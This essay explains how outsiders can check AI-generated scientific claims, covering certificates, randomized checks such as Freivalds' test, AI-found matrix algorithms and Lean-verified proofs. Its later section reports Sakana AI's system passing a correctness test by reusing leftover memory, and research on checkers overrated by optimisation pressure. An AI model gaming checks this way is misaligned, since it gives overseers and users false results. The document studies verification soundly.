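# Verifying AI-Generated Scientific Claims from Their Outputs Alone

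## What it means to check a claim without the model

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, propose molecules and ways to make them, forecast events and estimate causal effects. The companies behind the strongest systems mostly keep the workings private, so outside scientists usually have to judge whether a result is true from the result alone. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, argue that checking in general is becoming the slow step in science, because AI generates plausible hypotheses much faster than experts can test them by hand.

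How much an outsider can verify depends heavily on the kind of claim. If an AI system claims that 1,000,009 is not prime because it equals 293 × 3,413, anyone can check the multiplication on paper in a minute, without knowing anything about the system. But if the same system estimates a 3% chance that a particular dam will fail next year, the outcome will provide little evidence about whether the estimate was right. If the dam stands, that fits a forecast of 3% almost as well as a forecast of 1%, since the two gave survival a 97% and a 99% chance. If it fails, the forecast looks worse, but events with a 3% chance do happen. A reader therefore needs to know something about where the 3% came from before taking it seriously.

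The output is whatever the developer releases with a claim, such as the two factors, a proof file, a list of atomic coordinates or a probability. A closed model is an AI system whose code, training data and weights outsiders cannot inspect, though they may be able to send it questions. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the system's behaviour. A check is any procedure for testing a claim against axioms, as in mathematics, or against data.

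A check is sound if it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a known, small probability. Multiplying out the factors of 1,000,009 to confirm that it isn't prime is a sound check, but asking a mathematician whether it looks prime is not. A sound check can still fail to give an answer. Dividing 1,000,009 by every number from 2 to 100 doesn't settle whether it is prime, because its smallest factor is 293. A certificate is extra material supplied with an answer that lets anyone confirm it with little work. The pair of factors is a certificate that 1,000,009 is not prime. Without it, a sceptic would have to search for factors, which for very large numbers can take far more work than multiplying them.

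### Claims about the world and claims about the model

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal systems had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question was whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, a breakdown called a singularity. The system proved that this can happen when a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion. OpenAI released the proof and a version in Lean, a proof assistant that lets a computer check each step.

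The claim that the Navier-Stokes equations allow a singularity is about the world, so its truth does not depend on which system or person came up with the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that anyone can run the Lean check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

The same announcement, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), also contains claims about the model. According to OpenAI, a group of about 10,000 agents, which are copies of the model working in parallel, found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, had been working on a closely related problem. OpenAI says that neither the agents nor its researchers saw the pair's unpublished work.

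The dispute is about how the proof was produced, which the proof file does not show. The file would be the same if one person had written it over twenty years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked publicly whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part. OpenAI denies that it accessed the pair's specific user data, but concedes that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Checking the proof in Lean cannot settle that question; an outsider would need to see training data and logs.

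We can tell the two kinds of claim apart by asking whether a true claim could become false if somebody else had produced the output. That change could make "The system found the proof without seeing rival work" false, but it wouldn't affect "The equations allow a singularity." By the same test, "This dam has a 3% chance of failing" is about the dam, while "this system's 3% forecasts come true about 3% of the time" is about the system. A reader who wants to rely on the dam forecast will probably want evidence for both claims.

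### Why the origin might not matter

For claims about the world, there is a short argument that outsiders can ignore the model altogether:

1. The truth of a claim about the world does not depend on who or what produced it.
2. A person who has good enough evidence for a claim is justified in believing it.
3. For some claims, an outsider can get good enough evidence from a check that assumes nothing about the model.
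4. So an outsider can be justified in believing those claims while knowing nothing about how the model found them.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which needs a separate defence for each kind of output. It holds for the factorisation but looks doubtful for the dam. The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, since the origin of a proof can still matter a great deal for credit, ownership and guessing what the model will do next.

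The easiest claims to check without the model are in mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a research version of its model Claude had improved a long-standing result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The model's first 650 ideas all failed, and the employee prompting it, who was not a mathematician, mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Readers don't need to weigh this history when deciding whether to believe the theorem, because the proof came with a version in Lean that a computer can check.

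Checking a claim without the model relies on a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach put in its standard form in 1938 and Karl Popper later took up. It separates how a scientist arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) from the reasons for accepting the idea once it is stated (the context of justification). A scientist can legitimately arrive at a hypothesis through a hunch or a lucky accident, as long as the evidence offered for it afterwards is of a different kind.

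Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies the distinction to neural networks, whose workings even specialists cannot interpret. Many philosophers had worried that scientists could not justify results from such networks. Duede replies that the worry applies when scientists treat the network's output as the finding, but not when they use the output to decide where to look and then justify what they find by other means. Duede supports this argument with two cases.

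One comes from the mathematics of knots. Davies and colleagues suspected in 2021 that a knot's geometry was connected to its signature, a whole number that mathematicians compute from the knot by algebraic means. They trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, where chance would have given 25%, so some connection very likely existed. The researchers then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input, and three quantities stood out. From these the mathematicians defined a new one, the "natural slope" of a knot, and guessed a formula linking it to the signature. They constructed awkward knots that broke the guess, repaired it, and proved the repaired version:

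|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, c is a fixed constant, vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot in a particular geometry, and inj(K) measures how narrow that space gets. The proof does not mention the network, so the theorem would still hold if the 78% had been a fluke or a programming error.

In the other case, DeVries and colleagues trained a network in 2018 to predict which small tiles of ground would have aftershocks following a large earthquake. They scored predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen tile with an aftershock is rated higher than a randomly chosen tile without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network 0.85. The researchers then looked for known physical quantities that tracked the network's predictions. Three measures of stress in the rock, which seismologists had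 not thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in those predictions. Duede argues that the revised theory is justified because it fits physical first principles, helps explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory did.

This second case is the weaker of the two. A proof fully justifies a theorem, whereas a theory of aftershocks needs continuing support from new earthquakes, and the network's predictions first made these three quantities look important. Discovery and justification are separate in both cases, but in seismology researchers have to maintain that separation by testing the theory on new data.

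Duede's condition is that the output must not serve as its own justification. Because the condition concerns the reason for belief, the Navier–Stokes proof can meet it even though the AI system wrote the proof itself and did not merely hint at a theorem for people to prove. A reader meets the condition by accepting the theorem because the proof passed an independent check, rather than because OpenAI's model produced it. Duede's own example of a network whose outputs scientists do treat as findings is one that predicts protein structures, where the predicted shape is itself the result.

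### When belief has to rest on the source

Nobody can check the dam forecast by arithmetic, so a reader who believes the 3% is relying on whoever or whatever issued it and has a reason to examine that source. Philosophers have developed this view in detail. Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapt the theory to computer simulations. Under their version, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even though no human could follow every step of the computation. They borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine, in which a good cup makes another good cup tomorrow more likely if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

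A single cup doesn't reveal which machine made it, and when a computation is too long to follow, studying its steps will not reveal its reliability either. Durán and Formanek therefore look for evidence outside the simulation, in four places:

- verification and validation, which compare the program with the mathematics behind it and its results with measurements;
- robustness analysis, which asks whether differently built models agree;
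- the record of which techniques have worked before and which have failed;
- the knowledge of experts.

They consider expert knowledge rather weak support by itself, and verification and validation stronger support. Their example of robustness is a pair of influenza simulations for Italy, one tracking individual people and the other tracking populations connected by travel. The predicted peak times were close, though the travel-based model's estimate of the share of people affected was 5% to 10% higher. This agreement is some evidence about real epidemics, but it is weaker than it looks if the models share a mistaken assumption.

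In Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek disagree on this point. They require the researcher to have reasons for trusting the methods that establish reliability, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. With a closed model, an outsider can fail to meet this requirement at the first step, well before an infinite regress becomes a problem. Even if the model is highly reliable, an outsider who has no grounds for thinking so should not rely on it.

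High accuracy on a test is the most obvious ground for believing a model's output, but it can mislead. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and discusses a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It reached 0.954 on the same kind of score as the aftershock network. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had picked up some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán objects that this pattern is no reason to believe that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and developers can also manufacture a high score through their choice of data and settings. Durán therefore wants further evidence of reliability, including how the developers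 gathered data and built the system, whether it makes sense given established science, and how it has held up under criticism from other researchers. The account leaves open how to weigh these kinds of evidence when they conflict.

In practice, a reader often has both a way to check a claim and some knowledge of its source. The weaker the check, the more the source's reliability matters. Suppose a check accepts every true claim and accepts a false one with probability e. Once a claim passes, the odds that it is true equal the odds beforehand divided by e. If a source is right only 1% of the time and e is one in a million, a claim from that source that passes is about 99.99% likely to be true, so the source's poor record hardly matters. If e is 5%, the same claim is only about 17% likely to be true, while a passing claim from a source that is right 90% of the time is more than 99% likely to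 be true.

### Opacity and closure

A model is closed when its owner does not let outsiders look inside it. Most of the philosophical literature is about a different obstacle, opacity. In 2009, Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that matters for judging its results. Neural networks are opaque in this sense even to the people who build them. Duede notes that anyone who has a network can read all its weights, but the numbers have no intelligible meaning in terms of the knots or earthquakes it models.

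*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) comes close to this distinction with "shallow opacity", as when a bank's computer rejects a credit application and the bank doesn't tell the customer why, although it could find out. Müller contrasts this with systems that experts do not understand and systems that no expert ever could. But a company can also withhold a model that it does not understand, so closure and opacity can occur separately or together. A network with published weights is open but opaque, while a bank's secret rulebook for loans is closed but clear to the bank. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system is both closed and opaque, and it would still be opaque if its weights were published.

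The scientists in Duede's two cases had access to their networks. Davies and colleagues measured their network's sensitivity to its inputs, which would have been very hard with someone else's closed model. A closed model would have made the discovery harder, but the proof would have been just as easy to check. Duede's argument therefore extends easily to closed models, at least for claims that can be checked independently.

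Computational reliabilism is less suited to checking a claim without the model. It relies on evidence from outside the algorithm, but the company holds much of that evidence, including how staff collected the training data, how they tested the code, and which earlier versions failed. An outsider can compare published predictions with measurements and, if the company allows it, put new questions to the model. Repeating Wu and Zhang's test with random labels would require the training data and the ability to retrain the network.

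Many people could not make use of access to a model even if they had it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that reliability belongs to the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including how that person interprets the output. They imagine a rescue robot whose screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may take the door as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can lead to a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. How much reliability a person should demand also depends on the moral stakes. Since users and the public seldom know enough to judge how reliable the process is or how reliable it needs to be, Schmidt and Blatt conclude that they must rely on certification by institutions. For a closed model, the certifier would need access that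 the public lacks.

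## Why checking can cost less than finding, and when it does not

Someone factoring 1,000,009 by trying the prime numbers in order would fail 61 times before reaching 293, but confirming the factors takes one multiplication. When checking an answer takes much less work than finding it, the difference is called the verification-generation asymmetry. It is why an outsider with a laptop can sometimes check the work of a company with a data centre. The saving is enormous for some problems, but others offer none, and a few answers take more work to check than to find.

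### Short certificates

Suppose an employee at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses this example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Given a list of 300 names, a computer can check whether all 44,850 pairs are friends almost instantly. Without a list, nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300 users, and there are far too many groups to try.

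Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer fast. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check fast, so the certificate must be fairly short. For example, NP includes the question of whether a network contains a group of mutual friends of a given size, and the certificate is a list of their names. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer.

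The P versus NP problem is the question of whether the two classes are the same. Finding groups of friends is equivalent to tens of thousands of other problems, including planning the shortest tour through a list of cities, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Most researchers think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, and Fortnow doubts that AI will settle the question soon.

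AI systems have, however, proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The determinant and the permanent are two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, by formulas that differ only in their plus and minus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of the table's size. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that no fixed power is enough for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have seen this result as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. P ≠ NP itself, the claim that some answers are much harder to find than to check, remains a conjecture.

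### Checking a program without trusting it

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking a program's answers one at a time instead of trying to prove in advance that the program is correct. Their checker examines an answer and may also run the program on other inputs. It should accept the answer if the program is correct on every input, and report an error with high probability if the answer is wrong. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to take less time than the program, since otherwise it could simply be a second program for the same problem, with bugs of its own.

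One of their examples concerns networks, meaning dots joined by lines. Two networks can look different on paper although one is just the other with its dots relabelled. Suppose a program reports that networks G and H are not relabellings of each other. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result is a relabelling of G. If the claim is true, a correct program will answer "yes" exactly when the coin chose G. If the claim is false, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from G or H, so the program's answer agrees with the coin only half the time. A false claim has about one chance in a million of passing 20 such tests.

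This method works on a closed model because it does not depend on how the program reaches its answers. But the checker has to ask the program new questions, so an outsider who has only a published answer cannot use the method.

Certifying algorithms, which Kurt Mehlhorn and colleagues developed in the 2000s, remove the need for questions by supplying a certificate with every answer. Suppose a program must divide people into two teams with no rivals on the same team. If it finds such a division, the division is its own certificate. If none exists, the program outputs a ring of an odd number of people, each a rival of the next, such as three people who are all rivals. The teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people. The user has to trust this short argument and a simple checking program, but doesn't have to trust the program that produced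 the answer.

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives several other cases, including certificates that a large number is prime and certificates that a solution to an optimisation problem is the best possible. Suppose an AI system claims that the largest possible value of x + y is 3 when x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 5. The values x = 2 and y = 1 show that 3 is possible. Adding the two conditions gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y cannot exceed 3. The certificate consists of the two values and the instruction to add the conditions, and it takes seconds to check even if finding it took a long time.

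### Freivalds' test

Some answers need no certificate beyond themselves. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the schoolbook way to multiply two n × n matrices A and B combines every row of A with every column of B, which takes n³ multiplications. For n = 10,000, that is a trillion. If a closed model hands over a matrix C and claims that AB = C, an outsider can use a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977:

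1. Make a list r of n numbers by tossing a coin for each, with heads as 1 and tails as 0.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. A wrong C sometimes passes, as an example in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (2026) shows. Let A and B both be the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, so AB is the same matrix. Let the proposed C have rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). Then AB − C has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). If r is (1, 1), the 1 and the −1 cancel and the wrong C passes. The test catches the error if r is (1, 0) or (0, 1), which are two of the four possible lists.

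A single round accepts any wrong product with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C contains a nonzero number d, say in column j. With all the other coin tosses fixed, changing the toss for position j from tails to heads changes the row's total by d, so the total can be zero for at most one of the two outcomes. The probability that 20 independent rounds all accept a wrong product is therefore at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

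Each round multiplies a matrix by a list three times, according to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), and each of these takes n² multiplications of numbers. For n = 10,000, 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, less than a hundredth of the trillion that the schoolbook method needs. The true figure is lower, since multiplying by 0 or 1 takes no effort.

The saving depends on the task. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on outsourcing the computations of language models, points out that the test does not help check the product of a matrix and a single list of numbers. This is because the test requires multiplications of the same kind, so an outsider might as well redo the calculation.

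### Algorithms that an AI system found

A method for multiplying matrices is itself something an AI system can discover and an outsider can check. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method forms seven products, including m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, and then adds and subtracts them to get the entries of the answer. The top right entry should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. According to Strassen's scheme it equals m₃ + m₅, and expanding the brackets confirms this:

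m₃ + m₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

Using one fewer multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. A computer can apply the scheme again to those entries, so the saving compounds.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system in which language models propose programs and automated evaluators score them. The system found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's method. An outsider can check it by expanding the brackets as above. Each matrix has 16 entries, so there are 256 ways to pair an entry of A with an entry of B. Each of the 16 entries in the answer has one coefficient for every pair, which makes 4,096 coefficients to compare. In a correct scheme, 64 of them are 1 and the rest are 0. A laptop can do this check almost instantly. The check covers all 4 × 4 matrices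 because it compares formulas rather than particular numbers, and it leaves no chance of error.

The original scheme used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) converted it into an equivalent scheme without them. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) has since reduced the additions and other minor steps from 315 to 204, in a version that works in any number system that allows division by 2. In systems where 1 + 1 = 0, an earlier scheme needs only 47 multiplications.

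For very large matrices, other methods are better in theory. Researchers compare them by the exponent, the smallest power of n at which the number of operations has to grow. Strassen's method gives 2.807 and the 48-multiplication scheme gives 2.792. Decades of work on more elaborate methods lowered the exponent to about 2.3713, and *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered it by a further 0.0002. In October 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Its proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not write them down. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit one.

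On 24 November OpenAI proved that 9/4 is also the lowest possible exponent. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that every method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. A reader can check AlphaEvolve's scheme by expanding brackets, but this claim covers every possible scheme, including those nobody has thought of, and the argument runs to 111 pages. The bound is also weak for small matrices. For n = 4 it guarantees only that a scheme needs at least 12 multiplications, so it doesn't show whether 48 is the best possible.

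The theorem implies that Freivalds' test takes less work than computing the product once the matrices are large enough, since the test takes a number of operations proportional to n² and computing the product takes about n^2.25. Before the theorem, the exponent might have been 2, and the test might have had no lasting advantage. But the saving depends on the coin tosses. In 2023 *Correcting matrix products over the ring of integers* described it as unknown whether an efficient version could do without them, and offered one for whole-number matrices that is fast when C contains few wrong entries. To count on that speed, an outsider has to assume that the model got few entries wrong. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* shows that, for matrices of real numbers, a check without randomness that works on every input has the same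 exponent as computing the product, so it saves almost no work. To save a great deal, a reader has to accept some chance of error, such as one in a million.

### When there is no short certificate

A list of names is enough to show that a network contains 300 people who are all friends with one another. It is much less clear what would show that no such group exists. The definition of NP requires a short certificate only for "yes" answers.

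In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek determined for which n one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for n = 7,824, and a list of 7,824 colours proves it. The list takes up about a kilobyte, and a laptop can check it in moments. It is impossible for n = 7,825, and the computer proof of this took up about 200 terabytes because it had to rule out all 2^7825 colourings, which it did in groups. They compressed the proof into a 68-gigabyte file from which others can rebuild it.

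Most complexity theorists expect that some "no" answers to NP questions lack short certificates, but nobody has proved this. Either way, if an AI system reports that no molecule in some enormous family has a certain property and supplies no certificate, an outsider may have to repeat the search to check the claim.

A claim that something works for every input can be even harder to check. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) studies reductions, programs that translate one problem into another while preserving the answer. Writing down a candidate is easy, but verifying it means confirming that it preserves the answer for every input of a given length, which adds a layer of difficulty beyond that of the two problems themselves. There are about 10³⁰ possible inputs of only 100 bits, so passing a few million tests doesn't establish much unless there is also a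 reason to expect the remaining cases to behave the same way.

For some properties of programs, no general check exists, however much computing power is available. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, somebody could write a program that runs the decider on its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops", so either answer would be wrong.

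If a program stops, a sceptic can confirm it by running the program and waiting, so the run serves as a kind of certificate. A program that runs forever may have no certificate at all, and *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains why. Suppose some fixed set of axioms could always prove either that a given program stops or that it doesn't. A computer could then decide whether any program stops by listing every possible proof in order until it reached the relevant one, but Turing proved that no computer can decide this for every program. So for any reliable set of axioms, some programs run forever but the axioms cannot prove that they do.

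### Is checking easier in general?

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used the halting problem to challenge the common view that verification is easier than generation. Wentworth argued that people who hold this view tend to be thinking of NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would mean only that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than generating. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it stops.

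Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied that the view that checking is easier than finding rests mostly on everyday experience. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and auditors catch a good deal of fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into committing it. Christiano also thought that the halting example depended on accepting awkward cases. Somebody who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a more precise ruler. Likewise, somebody who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

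Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when a claim covers every possible input, especially if an adversary may have hidden a flaw. For example, writing a secure program takes less work than confirming that an existing one has no holes. Christiano accepted this for arbitrary software but observed that a correct report of a security hole is usually easy to confirm, because somebody can carry out the attack. One AI system could look for holes in another's work, and people would only have to check its reports. Wentworth doubted that people would always recognise a real flaw when shown one, and cited the unreliability of juries. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an expert 10 or 100 hours to confirm. He had found that the tricks in a contest for deceptive code were easy to recognise once somebody pointed them out.

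Christiano's policy of sending back whatever is hard to check is good for people who can use it. A journal can refuse an AI-written theorem until it comes with a proof that a computer can check. A reader of a published forecast usually can't demand an easily checked version, and for some true claims, perhaps including the one about 7,825, no such version exists. A hole-finding system also helps more when it finds a hole than when it doesn't, since it may have found nothing only because it didn't search hard enough.

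Another participant in the debate pointed out that, for any fixed yes-or-no question, checking is never harder than answering if the checker may choose the method, because the checker can ignore the certificate and rerun the program that produced the answer. People outside the company that runs a closed model can't do this because they don't have the program.

In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that Christiano actually believed the stronger claim that verification is generally easy, not just easier than discovery. The difference matters to outsiders because most readers lack the resources to check a 200-terabyte proof, even if checking it takes less work than discovering it.

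### Three tests of a useful check

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, say that a check should be sound, take far less work than generating an answer, and stay reliable when a system searches for outputs that will pass it.

Freivalds' test meets all three conditions if the checker tosses the coins after receiving C. A system that knew in advance that r would be (1, 1) could submit the wrong matrix from the earlier example and pass every time. If the checker tosses the coins afterward, any wrong matrix, even one designed to deceive, has at most a 1/2 chance of passing each round. The kernel of a proof assistant, the small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof, is meant to provide the same kind of guarantee. The number of attempts still matters. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) show in *NOVA* that once real results become rare, even a low rate of false acceptances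 can let in invalid results faster than real ones.

The Japanese company Sakana AI had trouble with the third condition in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to rewrite programs for Nvidia chips, and kept the versions that ran faster while still passing a test of correctness. Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outsiders who ran the published code got very different results, and one reported a threefold slowdown. They traced the discrepancy to a flaw in the test, which some programs could pass by reusing memory that still held the right answer from an earlier run of the original program. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way around the test. A search that tries many versions and keeps the highest scores will tend to find such a flaw, even if a programmer might never have stumbled on it. The outsiders discovered the problem using only the code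 and a suitable chip, without access to the AI system.

This can happen even when a system is not trying to deceive anyone. Reddy and Karmakar set up small puzzles in which the goal was to match a hidden program of four arithmetic steps. One checker ran each candidate program on eight inputs and counted the correct outputs. The other was a simple statistical model, trained on 1,000 scored examples, that rated candidates by which steps they contained. They then generated candidates at random and kept the one the checker rated highest. With the checker that ran the programs, the average true score of the chosen candidate rose from 0.079 with one candidate to 0.831 with 2,048. With the statistical checker, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104, although the checker's own ratings kept climbing. The larger pools contained more programs that the checker overrated.

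In a larger version with about 10 billion possible programs, the true score levelled off instead of falling. Reddy and Karmakar also tested language models as judges of computer code. Prompting another model to mislead the judge did not raise the judge's ratings. But when they selected the programs that the judge rated highest from a large set of ordinary attempts, those ratings were far too high, though stronger judges were less prone to this error.

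Language models can often recognise a right answer that they cannot produce, but this does not necessarily make them reliable checkers. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. They then trained the models on a changed version of each fact. The models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one when asked about it.

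### The verifier's law

Developers can also use a cheap check to train an AI system, by rewarding it for answers that pass. The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a general claim about this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. The "law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that help:

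- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- a computer can check many at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

AlphaEvolve's work fits this description well. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can measure and rank every attempt.

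The law is best read as a conjecture about training. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that nearly all of them have the first four properties. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample leaves out most of the tasks that could count against the law. The law also covers only "solvable" tasks, so its defenders can say that any task AI fails at was not solvable. For example, a computer can instantly check a proposed factorization of a number with hundreds of digits, but a wrong guess gives no sign of being close, so the task lacks the fifth property and a model has little to learn from in training.

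Even if the law is true, it does not show that any particular answer is right. A model that has learned from millions of checked proofs can still produce a false one, so the reader has to check each proof that matters. If the developer trained the model to pass the same check that the reader plans to use, a passing answer deserves suspicion unless the check is sound. Success at tasks that a computer can grade also does not necessarily carry over to tasks that it cannot. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to test on a general population.

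## Proofs checked by computer

Some proofs are too long or too technical for anyone to check by reading. If the author writes such a proof in Lean or another proof assistant, a computer can check it. The largest test of this so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem connected with the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude.

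Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a prose version of the proof ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge chose not to publish it. The release instead consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines in total. Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument, but the Lean community announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

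### What the kernel does

Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "natural number" for 7. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the theorem's statement.

Suppose someone has proved that the square of every even number is even. In Lean, this theorem works like a function that takes a number n and a proof that n is even, and returns a proof that n² is even. Given 6 and a proof that 6 is even, it returns a proof that 6² is even. The proof that 6 is even is itself a small expression, made of the number 3 and a calculation that 3 + 3 = 6. If someone supplies 6 and a proof that 8 is even, the kernel rejects the expression because the proof is about a different number. A long proof consists of an enormous number of steps like applying this theorem to 6.

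People seldom write these expressions themselves. They type commands such as "simplify", which a much larger part of Lean turns into expressions. That part is complicated and sometimes goes wrong, but *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust it, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. The same reasoning applies to a language model that writes the commands. If Claude cites a theorem that doesn't exist, or uses one where its conditions fail, the commands won't produce an expression of the right type.

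*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Until recently, people had to translate proofs by hand into a form a computer could check. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and came to some 500,000 lines. In 2026 AI systems became good enough to do the translation, which mathematicians call autoformalisation. One of Anthropic's internal models took 11 days to write a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in the 1990s with Richard Taylor's help. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been formalising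 a more modern proof, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's version follows an exposition from 1995.

On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard published a guide to claims that a computer has checked a proof, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It sets out four questions to ask, especially when an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
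2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Buzzard warns about a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles without an error but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

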